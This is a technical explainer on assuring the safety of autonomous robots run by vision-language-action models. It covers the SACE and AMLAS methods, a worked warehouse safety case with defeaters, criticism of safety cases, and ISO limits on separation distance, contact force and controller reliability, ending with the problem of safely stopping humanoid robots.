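The first two rows have different causes but the same result, so Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the written scenario: the robot is following its path, a person is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. This suits a VLA because an engineer can see that it kept going but can't easily find out what its belief was.

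In the third stage, the engineers write the safe operating concept, a list of requirements on the behaviour of the whole robot. A typical entry reads "While the robot is moving, when a person is in its path, the robot shall stop before reaching the person". It does not mention brakes or cameras, because the engineers have not yet decided which part will do what. The concept can also include a smaller operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones.

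In the fourth stage, the engineers divide each requirement among the parts. The requirement to stop becomes a detection distance for the scanner, a time limit for the safety controller and a braking distance for the wheels. The engineers have to show that if all three parts meet their requirements, the robot meets its own. If a bought-in scanner turns out to have too short a range, they have to change the design and divide the requirements again.

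Stage five covers the design and the reasons for it. A second scanner identical to the first will miss the same things, so Hawkins and colleagues want redundant parts to differ, for example because separate teams developed them or because they follow different specifications. Someone who did not work on the design has to review it, and for a high-risk system that person may have to come from another organisation.

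A design can satisfy every requirement and still be dangerous in a way that no requirement covers. In the sixth stage, engineers use a list of prompts to search for such failures. For "part of", they ask what happens if a camera detects only part of an object. "Intermittent" could lead them to consider a worker who keeps disappearing behind a pallet, causing the robot to stop and start. "Erroneous but credible" covers wrong information that looks right, which is harder to catch than a dead sensor.

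The seventh stage deals with the other half of the top claim. The robot has to recognise when it has left its operating domain, as it might in the warehouse by rolling onto a wet floor. It then has to switch safely to another mode and follow a plan that minimises risk while it is outside. In the eighth stage, the engineers choose their tests and other checks, justify the choice, carry them out and connect the results to the requirements.

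SACE covers a single system up to its deployment. Hawkins and colleagues leave out the safety work that an operator does afterwards and the extra risks from several autonomous systems working together. This gap matters for a fleet of 100 robots, because two robots that each behave correctly could stop for one another in front of a fire exit and stay there.

### AMLAS, for the parts that learn

York has a companion method, AMLAS, for components that developers trained rather than programmed. A first version appeared as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), and Paterson and colleagues have since described the method with a worked example. AMLAS has six stages, in which developers determine which safety requirements apply to the component, translate them into requirements for a learned model, justify the data, justify the training, test the model on data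 not used in its training, and check it again inside the complete system.

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a camera system that has to recognise stop signs. They start from how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles and derive three requirements. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of video frames. Fewer than 1% of frames may produce a false detection. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

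Developers of image detectors don't usually measure these directly. They use a score called mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed detections. So the second stage replaces the three requirements with a single score of at least 0.90. The detector must also keep this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when something hides up to half of the sign.

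A detector can achieve its required score and still fail the safety requirement that the score was meant to represent. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in a little under 6 seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 170 frames. If the detector misses 5% of them at random, it still has more than 160 chances to find the sign. But a detector that finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finds the twentieth can also score about 0.95 over the whole test set. It passes the requirement of 0.90, yet the car drives through one junction in 20 without detecting the sign. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the score implies the original safety requirements, and in this case it doesn't. The developers would need a limit on misses for each sign.

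The third stage checks whether the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Balance is difficult because the examples that matter most for safety are often the rarest. A warehouse can easily record a million images of people standing. Images of someone lying under a shelf with only their legs in the aisle will probably have to be staged.

AMLAS is mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, such as image classifiers. Paterson and colleagues say that generative models, such as large language models, are not their main concern. A VLA fits AMLAS only partly. Behaviour cloning resembles ordinary training on labelled examples, with the demonstrator's action as the label, but its errors are harder to define. A stop sign is either present or absent, whereas many different arm movements may be acceptable in the same scene, and a slightly different one may hit somebody.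 The warehouse engineers could apply AMLAS much more easily to a separate person detector than to the VLA. For the VLA, it is wiser to build a case that still holds when the model outputs a bad movement.

### The BIG argument, UL 4600 and cases for general AI

SACE and AMLAS concern the machine and its parts. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider argument for AI systems of any capability, including general-purpose ones. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical questions, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects social and technical reasons, so that a reader can trace a decision about who bears a risk to the engineering that follows from it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, in which effort is proportionate to risk. For the warehouse,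 a BIG safety case would also cover whether cleaners may face more risk so that pickers face less, which SACE treats as already settled.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to have a safety case made up of claims, argument and evidence. It gives criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable, including criteria for the maker's safety culture, and an independent assessor has to check the result. The standard doesn't set a test mileage or an acceptable injury rate. Loba and colleagues point out that it also doesn't describe a process for building the argument. A maker could therefore use SACE to build a case and UL 4600 to look for what is missing from it.

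All of this comes from industries where engineers specify a machine before they build it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that generative AI does not follow this order, because developers train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do. There may be no correct answer to test it against. The system's owner may also depend on a model from another company, which can change it without notice. The warehouse firm would be in this position if it licensed its VLA from a supplier that sent out updates overnight.

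Lee and colleagues respond with a vocabulary and a set of templates. They sort claims into three types, which can overlap: assertions, constraints and claims about capability. "The robot never exceeds 1.5 metres per second near a person" would be a constraint, and "the model cannot operate the forklift" would be a claim about capability. They also distinguish five kinds of argument, including a comparative one for cases where the best available claim is that the new system is no worse than the old one. They propose connecting claims to live measurements, so that the case changes as new results come in.

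The labels are useful mainly because different claims fail in different ways. An engineer can enforce a speed limit with a separate controller, but a claim that a model can't do something relies on testers having tried and failed to make it do so. The paper's case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates work for a machine that can physically injure people.

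### A small case for the warehouse robot

The top claim is the long one quoted above. Five smaller claims support it:

| Subclaim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The stated operating domain matches the real warehouse | Survey of floors and lighting; recordings from every shift, including the cleaners' |
| 2. The engineers have found the scenarios in which a robot could seriously injure someone | Decision analysis; outside review; near-miss reports from a trial |
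| 3. Inside the domain, the robots keep the combined risk of those scenarios under the limit and respect the constraints | Stopping, contact and load tests; fault analysis of the safety controller |
| 4. The robots remain acceptably safe when they leave the domain | Trials with wet floors, failed lights and unbriefed visitors |
| 5. The firm runs the robots as the case assumes | Briefing and maintenance records; drills in which supervisors stop and restart a robot |

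If the first two subclaims are false, the tests under the third may cover the wrong dangers. The fifth is included because the engineers can't guarantee by design that anyone will replace the brake pads.

Regulators would probably ask for most of this. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive. The expected evidence for an autonomous inspection robot covered normal operation, fallback modes and foreseeable misuse by operators. The case had to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and tests had to show that the safety system was independent of the AI.

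One branch under subclaim 3 concerns a cleaner who is kneeling still in the aisle. Taken down to the evidence, it looks like this:

- Claim 3.1: The robot stops before it reaches a person kneeling still in its path.
  - Context: dry, level floor; load of up to 15 kg; top speed of 1.5 metres per second.
  - Argument step: the safety controller stops the robot without help from the VLA, so it is enough to show that detection, reaction and braking all work.
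  - Claim 3.1.1: The laser scanner detects the person from at least 2 metres away. Evidence: 600 approaches to a kneeling dummy, and 10,000 simulated approaches.
  - Claim 3.1.2: The safety controller applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detection. Evidence: timing measurements and a fault analysis.
  - Claim 3.1.3: The robot then stops within 0.9 metres. Evidence: 200 brake tests at top speed with a full load.
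  - Assumption: the brakes are in the condition in which the engineers tested them. Subclaim 5 has to support this.

The distances fit together. During the reaction time the robot travels 0.3 metres, so it needs

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

in all, which leaves 0.8 metres between the robot and the cleaner. The VLA could misread the scene completely and the robot would still stop. An assessor can check the branch in an afternoon, which nobody could do with the VLA.

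### Attacking the case with defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. "Robots are unpredictable" isn't one, because no investigation could settle it. An assessor looking for defeaters in the kneeling-cleaner branch will find several.

One of them undermines the claim itself, because the scanner measures distance from the robot's body, but the robot sometimes drives with its arm stretched out in front. If the arm and the box reach 0.7 metres beyond the scanner, the margin shrinks from 0.8 metres to 0.1. The engineers can answer this fairly easily by having the safety controller limit the robot to a very low speed unless the arm is folded.

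The evidence for claim 3.1.1 has a less visible problem, which is that the physical tests and the simulation could agree because both make the same wrong assumption about posture. Suppose the engineers built the simulated person by copying the test dummy, which kneels upright. Real cleaners lean forward to scrub under the shelves, with their upper body out of the aisle and their lower legs flat on the floor. A calf in that position is perhaps 12 cm high. If the scanner's beam runs 20 cm above the floor, it passes over the leg and the scanner detects an empty aisle. The tests and the simulation would both miss this because neither includes a person in that position.

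A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the shared assumption is false, in which case both pieces of evidence mislead. Let $p$ be the probability that each one misleads for some separate reason of its own. Then

$$P(\text{both mislead}) = q + (1-q)\,p^2$$

With $q = 0.04$ and $p = 0.01$, the result is about 4%. Each piece of evidence alone has about a 5% chance of being misleading. Someone who assumed the two were independent would multiply 5% by 5% and get 0.25%, which is 16 times too low. The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows $q$. But the formula shows that another 10,000 simulated runs wouldn't help, because they can lower $p$ but not $q$. One test with a real cleaner's working posture would help more.

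A third defeater applies to the inference from the subclaims to the top claim. The top claim is about a fleet, but all the tests in this branch used a single robot. If one robot is following another and the one in front stops for a cleaner, the one behind may push it toward the cleaner. SACE does not cover this case, so the engineers would have to add a claim about the distance between robots.

The engineers can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the robot or narrowing the claim. For the posture problem, they could mount a second scanner close to the floor. They could also keep robots out of any aisle where a cleaner is working. This would remove the scenario from the operating domain, but the case would then depend more on subclaim 5, because somebody would have to make sure that the robots receive the cleaners' locations. If none of these responses is possible,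 the defeater stays in the case as an open doubt, and the person who approves the robot has to decide whether to accept it.

### Paper safety

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to prove what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence in favour and overlook the rest. Hazard analysts traditionally assume instead that the system can hurt someone and try to find out how. The kneeling dummy is the kind of mistake she had in mind, because the engineers chose a posture that seemed reasonable and, when the tests went well, nobody had a motive to try another.

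The standard example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to complete, and BAE Systems left some 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

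Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar complaint about AI safety cases from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that they make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a good case comes out of that work. In their view, developers should start the case at the beginning of the design and use it to decide what to build, rather than write it at the end to justify a product that is ready for sale. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the safety argument.

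The reply fairly describes how a safety case ought to work, but Leveson's complaint was about how people behave when they write one. The reply is also harder to judge than more specific remedies, and it comes from people with a stake in the method, since Habli co-wrote SACE, AMLAS and the BIG argument.

Independent review is the most obvious of them. Hawkins and colleagues require it for the design and suggest it as one way to check the list of hazardous scenarios. But formal independence is evidently not enough, because the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer of the warehouse case should be able to see the raw test data and visit the night shift. It would also help if the reviewer listed hazards before reading the list in the case, because anyone who has read about the upright dummy is likely to picture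 a person kneeling upright.

Another remedy is to record doubts about the argument, called defeaters, which Loba and colleagues include among the methods for managing its weaknesses. This addresses Leveson's point directly, because it makes someone responsible for looking for contrary evidence. But the Nimrod kept flying with hazards that BAE Systems had recorded and left open, so a list of defeaters protects people only if an unresolved entry can hold up approval.

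Authors can also state how confident they are. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the three claims about detection, reaction and braking. If their doubts are independent, their confidence that all three are true is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

which may surprise a manager who has seen "95%" on every page. Loba and colleagues mention a proposal by Herd and Burton to carry such uncertainty through a whole GSN argument with subjective logic, a form of probability that treats missing knowledge separately from evidence against a claim. The difficulty is that the starting figures are usually somebody's opinion, and a calculation can make an opinion look like a measurement. For most decisions in the warehouse, it is probably more useful to know which doubt would do the most damage if it turned out to be justified.

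Allowing an unresolved doubt to stop a deployment seems the most valuable of these remedies, because it still works when the authors are overconfident and the reviewer is reluctant to object. In the warehouse, no robot would enter an aisle with a cleaner in it until somebody had shown that the scanner can detect a leg lying flat on the floor.

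## Limits on speed, distance and contact force

The safety argument for the kneeling cleaner depends on detection distance, reaction time and braking distance, not on the VLA's proposed actions. Engineers were calculating limits like these for presses and robot arms long before VLAs existed.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the rules. ISO 13855 covers the distance between people and a dangerous machine. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added rules for robots that share a workspace with people. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066. The warehouse robot's wheels fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, so its engineers have to combine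 rules written for different machines.

Engineers can protect people from an unfenced robot in two main ways. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down and stops before it reaches anyone. With power and force limiting, the robot may sometimes touch people, but only with limited force.

### Distance from a fixed machine

Suppose the warehouse has a machine that wraps pallets, with a light curtain in front of it. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. The machine must be at a standstill before a person who has passed through the beams can reach it. ISO 13855 long gave the minimum distance as

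$$S = K \times T + C$$

Here $K$ is the speed at which the person approaches, $T$ is the time from detection to standstill, and $C$ is how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives $K$ as 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm per second for walking. If engineers measure $T$ on the machine, they have to use the slowest of ten measurements.

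If the light curtain detects anything at least 30 mm thick, the usual formula for $C$ gives $8 \times (30 - 14) = 128$ mm. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is $2{,}000 \times 0.3 + 128 = 728$ mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the engineers may recalculate with walking speed, which gives 608 mm.

The 2024 edition replaces $C$ with a term called $D_{DS}$ and adds a supplement $Z$ for problems such as measurement errors and weakening brakes:

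$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z$$

The approach speeds are conventions that have worked in practice. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in those 0.3 seconds and reaches the wrapping machine while it is still moving.

### Distance from a moving robot

When the machine itself moves, its own travel has to be added. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from the technical specification:

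$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and needs 0.9 metres to brake to a standstill. If it slows down evenly, braking takes 1.2 seconds, so a person can walk toward it for 1.4 seconds before it stops. The last three values in the table are invented allowances.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot stands still | 2.24 m |
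| $S_r$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.30 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot travels while braking | 0.90 m |
| $C$ | How far an arm can reach ahead of the legs that the scanner detects | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the measured position of the robot | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | 4.40 m |

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has its own version for moving hazards, which adds a single term, $S_M$, for the movement of the machine. As Pilz explains, this is the distance the machine would cover at its starting speed $v_0$ during the whole time $T$, minus what braking saves, plus any distance gained if the machine is still accelerating when the sensor reacts. The warehouse robot is already at top speed and brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared, so

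$$S_M = 1.5 \times 1.4 - \frac{1.25}{2} \times 1.2^2 = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

This equals $S_r + S_s$ in the older formula.

The robot needs only 1.2 metres for a cleaner who kneels still, and the safety case promised detection from 2 metres. Someone walking toward the robot needs more than twice those 2 metres. The engineers therefore need a separate claim for walking people, supported by a scanner that reliably detects them from 4.4 metres, or they have to lower the speed. With the same brakes and allowances, the distances are:

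| Robot speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 4.40 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 3.16 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.12 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.68 m |

If the engineers can only guarantee detection from 2 metres, the robot may drive at about 0.43 metres per second. Slowing down further reduces the required distance only slightly, because the person's reach and the measurement errors stay the same.

The formula also works only if the sensor has a clear view. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes sensor systems outside the robot that observe a fixed work area. The warehouse robot carries its scanner, and the shelves block the beam. A longer scanner range makes no difference if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead. The robot has to slow down before every gap between shelves, or the firm has to install sensors at the crossings.

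### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot arm that takes boxes from a shelf next to a worker can't stay 4 metres away from her, so engineers limit the force and pressure of any contact. IBF Solutions explains that force limits usually matter for blunt surfaces such as a padded arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges, where a small force on a small area can cut the skin.

How much the body tolerates also depends on whether it can move away. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which a moving part of the robot can clamp it against something else. An arm that bumps a worker's hand in open space makes transient contact. If the hand is resting against the shelf, the same movement clamps it, and the motors may keep pushing. ISO/TS 15066 generally allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in clamping. These are its values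 for four parts of the body, with the stiffness and mass that it assigns to each:

| Body region | Limit when clamped | Limit in a brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |
| Face | 65 N | none given | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg box. The specification gives no higher limit for a brief blow to the face, skull or forehead, because robots are not supposed to hit people there. This is a problem in the aisles, where a kneeling cleaner's head is about level with the lower shelves and the gripper. The engineers can't rely on contact limits to protect her, so they have to keep the arm away from her.

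The pressure limits come from experiments on pain. The bibliography of ISO's specification lists a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Other teams have since made similar measurements. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) used a home-made collision device on 90 Korean men, three times at each of 15 places. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men.

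These experiments measure pain because researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers to find out where injury begins. Park and colleagues assume that pain starts before even a mild injury, which is plausible for healthy adults. Contact within the limits can still hurt, however. ISO set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so three out of four volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

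The numbers also depend on the experiment. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a clinical trial with 37 people, two contact surfaces and two places on the body. The researchers also used the 75th percentile. Their results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which they attributed to different contact conditions. ISO wrote in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change. An engineer should treat 280 N as a sensible but uncertain convention, and leave a margin below it when designing an arm.

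### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't control the force of a collision directly, because the force builds up within milliseconds. It can control how fast it moves beforehand. To convert one limit into the other, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. Pressing a spring of stiffness $k$ until it pushes back with force $F$ stores the energy

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

In a collision this energy comes from the relative motion of the robot and the body part. If they approach each other at speed $v$, the energy available is

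$$E = \frac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_H\, m_R}{m_H + m_R}$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ that of the robot. The combined mass $\mu$ is always smaller than the lighter of the two. A light hand gets pushed aside and absorbs little energy, however heavy the robot is. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

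For an arm, the specification takes $m_R$ as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load, since the parts near the shoulder move more slowly than the gripper. Suppose the moving parts of the warehouse robot's arm weigh 16 kg and it holds a 15 kg box. Then $m_R$ is 23 kg. If the arm bumps a free hand,

$$\mu = \frac{0.6 \times 23}{0.6 + 23} = 0.585 \text{ kg}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.585 \times 75{,}000}} = 1.34 \text{ m/s}$$

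The same calculation gives 0.46 metres per second for the chest and 0.25 for the lower leg, because these parts have much more mass behind them and can't move aside as easily.

The limit for the hand applies only to blunt contact. For the back of the hand, the specification allows a brief pressure of about 380 N per square centimetre. If the corner of a box touches 0.2 square centimetres of skin, the permitted force is 76 N and the permitted speed drops to 0.36 metres per second. The engineers have to use whichever speed is lower.

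It falls much further when the hand is against a shelf. The hand can't recoil, so $\mu$ becomes the full 23 kg of the robot, and the limit for clamping is 140 N. The spring model then allows only

$$v_{\max} = \frac{140}{\sqrt{23 \times 75{,}000}} = 0.11 \text{ m/s}$$

Even this speed is too high if the motors keep pushing after contact. The arm must therefore move at less than a tenth of its open-space speed near shelves. The load also matters here, since the limit would be 0.18 metres per second without the box. For a free hand, the box hardly changes the result.

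A body part is not a perfect spring, so engineers also measure contacts with instruments. Bricher and Müller drove a robot arm against a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds, with the arm set to stop when it detected too much resistance in a joint. They derived their speed limits from the stricter values for clamping.

The model is even cruder for a mobile base, but it indicates the danger. If the robot and its box, which together weigh 135 kg, hit a worker's lower leg at 1.5 metres per second, the formula predicts a force of about 2,550 N, ten times the limit for a brief impact. To stay under the limit, the base would have to drive no faster than 0.15 metres per second. Contact limits can therefore protect people from the arm while the base is parked, but a moving base has to stop before it touches anyone.

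### How often the safety controller may fail

A control system must enforce all of these limits. ISO 13849-1, a standard for such systems, gives each safety function a performance level (PL) from a to e. A safety function is something the machine must do to prevent an immediate rise in risk, such as stopping when a person enters a zone. The level depends mainly on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. For example, a relay that sticks and keeps the motors powered is a dangerous failure, but a broken wire that stops the robot is not.

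| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | In the warehouse fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 4 to 40 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1.2 to 4 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.04 to 0.4 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.004 to 0.04 |

Under the old version of ISO 10218, nearly every safety function of an industrial robot needed performance level (PL) d. The new version sets a default level for each function. IBF Solutions lists PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain triggers. A designer can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. The number of mandatory functions has grown from a few to more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

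Very weak robots can have simpler controls, usually PL b. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the upper limits for this class as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm per second. The warehouse robot's arm is too heavy for this class.

If the stopping function of every warehouse robot only just met PL d, the fleet would have 0.4 dangerous failures a year. The firm is willing to accept 0.4 serious injuries a year, but a failed stopping function injures someone only if a person gets in the way before anybody discovers the fault. If that happened in one case out of ten, this function would use up a tenth of the fleet's injury limit.

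Engineers reach the higher levels mostly through redundancy. For example, a contactor, the heavy-duty switch that cuts power to the motors, can weld shut and leave the robot powered when it should stop. With two contactors in series, either one can cut the power. But if one welds shut, the other still works, so nobody notices the fault until the second one fails too. The controller therefore has to test each contactor regularly.

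Suppose each contactor fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, the controller tests both every $\tau = 24$ operating hours, and a share $\beta$ of failures has a common cause that disables both at once, such as overheating in the same cabinet. Then the rate at which the robot loses both is approximately

$$\big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\,\tau + \beta\lambda$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first part is about $8 \times 10^{-11}$ and the second is $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A single contactor would be in the PL c range, and the pair is in the PL d range. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes, so a third contactor in the same cabinet would help very little. The tests of the kneeling dummy had the same weakness, because they and the simulation relied on the same wrong assumption about posture.

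The grade for a complete function covers everything from the sensor to the motor. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design from their employer, Siemens, for an emergency stop with redundant parts. Its detection part fails dangerously about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ times per hour, and the part that evaluates the signal about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ times. In a fleet the size of the warehouse's, these two parts together would fail dangerously about once in 420 years. The third part is a pair of contactors that cut the power. This works for a machine that can stand still safely without power, but not for a humanoid that needs power to balance.

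### Mistakes that no part failure explains

A performance level covers failures of the safety control system, not errors a VLA makes while every part works. Suppose the VLA leaves a box halfway over the edge of a high shelf, and the box falls on a picker a minute later. A higher performance level for the stopping function wouldn't have helped the picker, and ISO's standard on distances explicitly excludes falling loads and objects thrown out by a machine.

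A performance level (PL) rating also doesn't show that the engineers gave the safety function the right task. A scanner can be part of a PL e system and still fail to detect a cleaner because its beam passes over her leg. Improving the electronics won't help until someone lowers the beam.

Developers sometimes add further protection that has no grade. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested also had its own laser-based obstacle stop. They left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the other systems. Such a function can still prevent accidents, but an assessor has no basis for crediting it with a specific reduction in risk. The same applies to software that checks the VLA's commands, unless its developers provide evidence of its reliability and independence.

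### Tools, loads and people outside the data

Every calculation above used a known arm, box and contact surface. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) has separate clauses on setting the load, the position of the tool and the shape of the gripper. With a conventional robot, the integrator enters these values once, but a VLA can pick up whatever the instruction seems to call for. If a worker tells the warehouse robot to "bring me the cutter", the blade might touch only 0.01 square centimetres of skin. Under the pressure limit for the back of the hand, the permitted speed would then be less than 2 cm per second, and that limit may not be valid for a blade.

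Engineers can calculate the limits for the most dangerous object in the operating domain and prevent the robot from carrying anything more dangerous. This is possible if the domain is restricted to closed boxes of up to 15 kg, although somebody still has to check the boxes for sharp corners. A household robot that handles knives, pans and cushions would have to recognise each object reliably or always move slowly enough to carry a knife safely.

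Whether the standards apply also depends on who is present. ISO's distance standard covers only people aged 14 and over, and Part 2 of the robot standard does not apply where members of the public or adults who are not at work have access (ISO, 2025). The warehouse is within these limits unless a school class visits, but a shop, a hospital corridor or a home is outside them.

Engineers have little data on how contact affects people other than healthy adults. Han and colleagues and Park and colleagues measured only men, and the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. A toddler's head is at the height of an adult's thigh, so a robot could keep to the limit for a thigh and hit a child in the face. An old person with brittle bones could suffer a fracture at a force that a healthy volunteer would call uncomfortable, and one with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing while a gripper injures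 the skin. For them, the assumption that pain comes before injury may be wrong. A maker of robots for care homes can't solve this by halving the limits, because nobody has shown that half is enough.

### The cost of going slowly

Strict limits protect people partly by making the robot do less work. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot covers a 30-metre aisle in 20 seconds. A detection range of 2 metres limits it to 0.43 metres per second, so the same aisle takes 70 seconds. The firm might then have to buy more robots to move the same number of boxes, which would lead to more encounters with people.

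A laser scanner makes this worse because it can't distinguish a person from other moving objects. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that other robots and automated vehicles, as well as people, may enter a robot's workspace. In a fleet of 100, many of the slowdowns would protect one robot from another.

Bricher and Müller tried to recover some of the lost time. They used four methods to locate people with a depth camera and learned models, and two of these methods located separate parts of the body. The robot arm worked at full speed while people were far away and slowed to a contact-safe speed when they came close. It did not have to stop, so they left the braking distance out of their formula. In a task that involved tightening three screws, the best method was more than 15% faster than a system with a laser scanner and up to 35% faster than an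 arm that always moved at the lowest speed.

These gains come from one task and one test person, and the researchers say the system is not certified or ready for use. Its processing delay alone added as much as 1.4 metres to the distance the arm had to keep. The position error could exceed half a metre beyond 5 metres from the camera, and one of the methods did not detect people at all in certain poses. The warehouse firm could use such a camera to make its robots slow down earlier than the scanner requires, since a mistake would then only delay work. If the camera could overrule the scanner and keep a robot at full speed, a learned model would become part of the safety function, and the firm would have to show how often that model fails to detect a person.

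## Stopping a robot that must balance

When the warehouse robot's safety controller cuts the power, spring-loaded brakes close and hold the robot still without electricity, software or sensors. Industrial safety standards assume a safe state of this kind. A walking humanoid stays upright only because software keeps correcting its posture, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

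Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes harmless when it loses power. A humanoid's safe state is to stand still under active control, and a software fault, a lost sensor signal, an overloaded motor, a hard push or an empty battery can end that state. The safety case for the kneeling cleaner relied on a simple controller that could stop the robot whatever the learned model did. In a humanoid, that controller can only send a stop command to the balancing software, which must be working to carry it out.

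The standards for electrical equipment distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on to brake the machine, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. Category 2 also brakes under power but leaves the power on after the machine has stopped.

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, ran into this problem early. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, told a trade-show audience that humanoid makers lacked even a basic emergency-stop button, Tech Briefs reported. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early Digit that fell if it lost communication with a safety controller outside its body. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop gently, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of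 its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the new controller provides safety functions at performance level (PL) d. That rating doesn't show how reliably the balancing software carries out the controller's commands.

### The Siemens experiment

In a study from August 2026, Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, to test the limits of established methods. In a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, the robot picked up a one-inch cube, carried it and put it down. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

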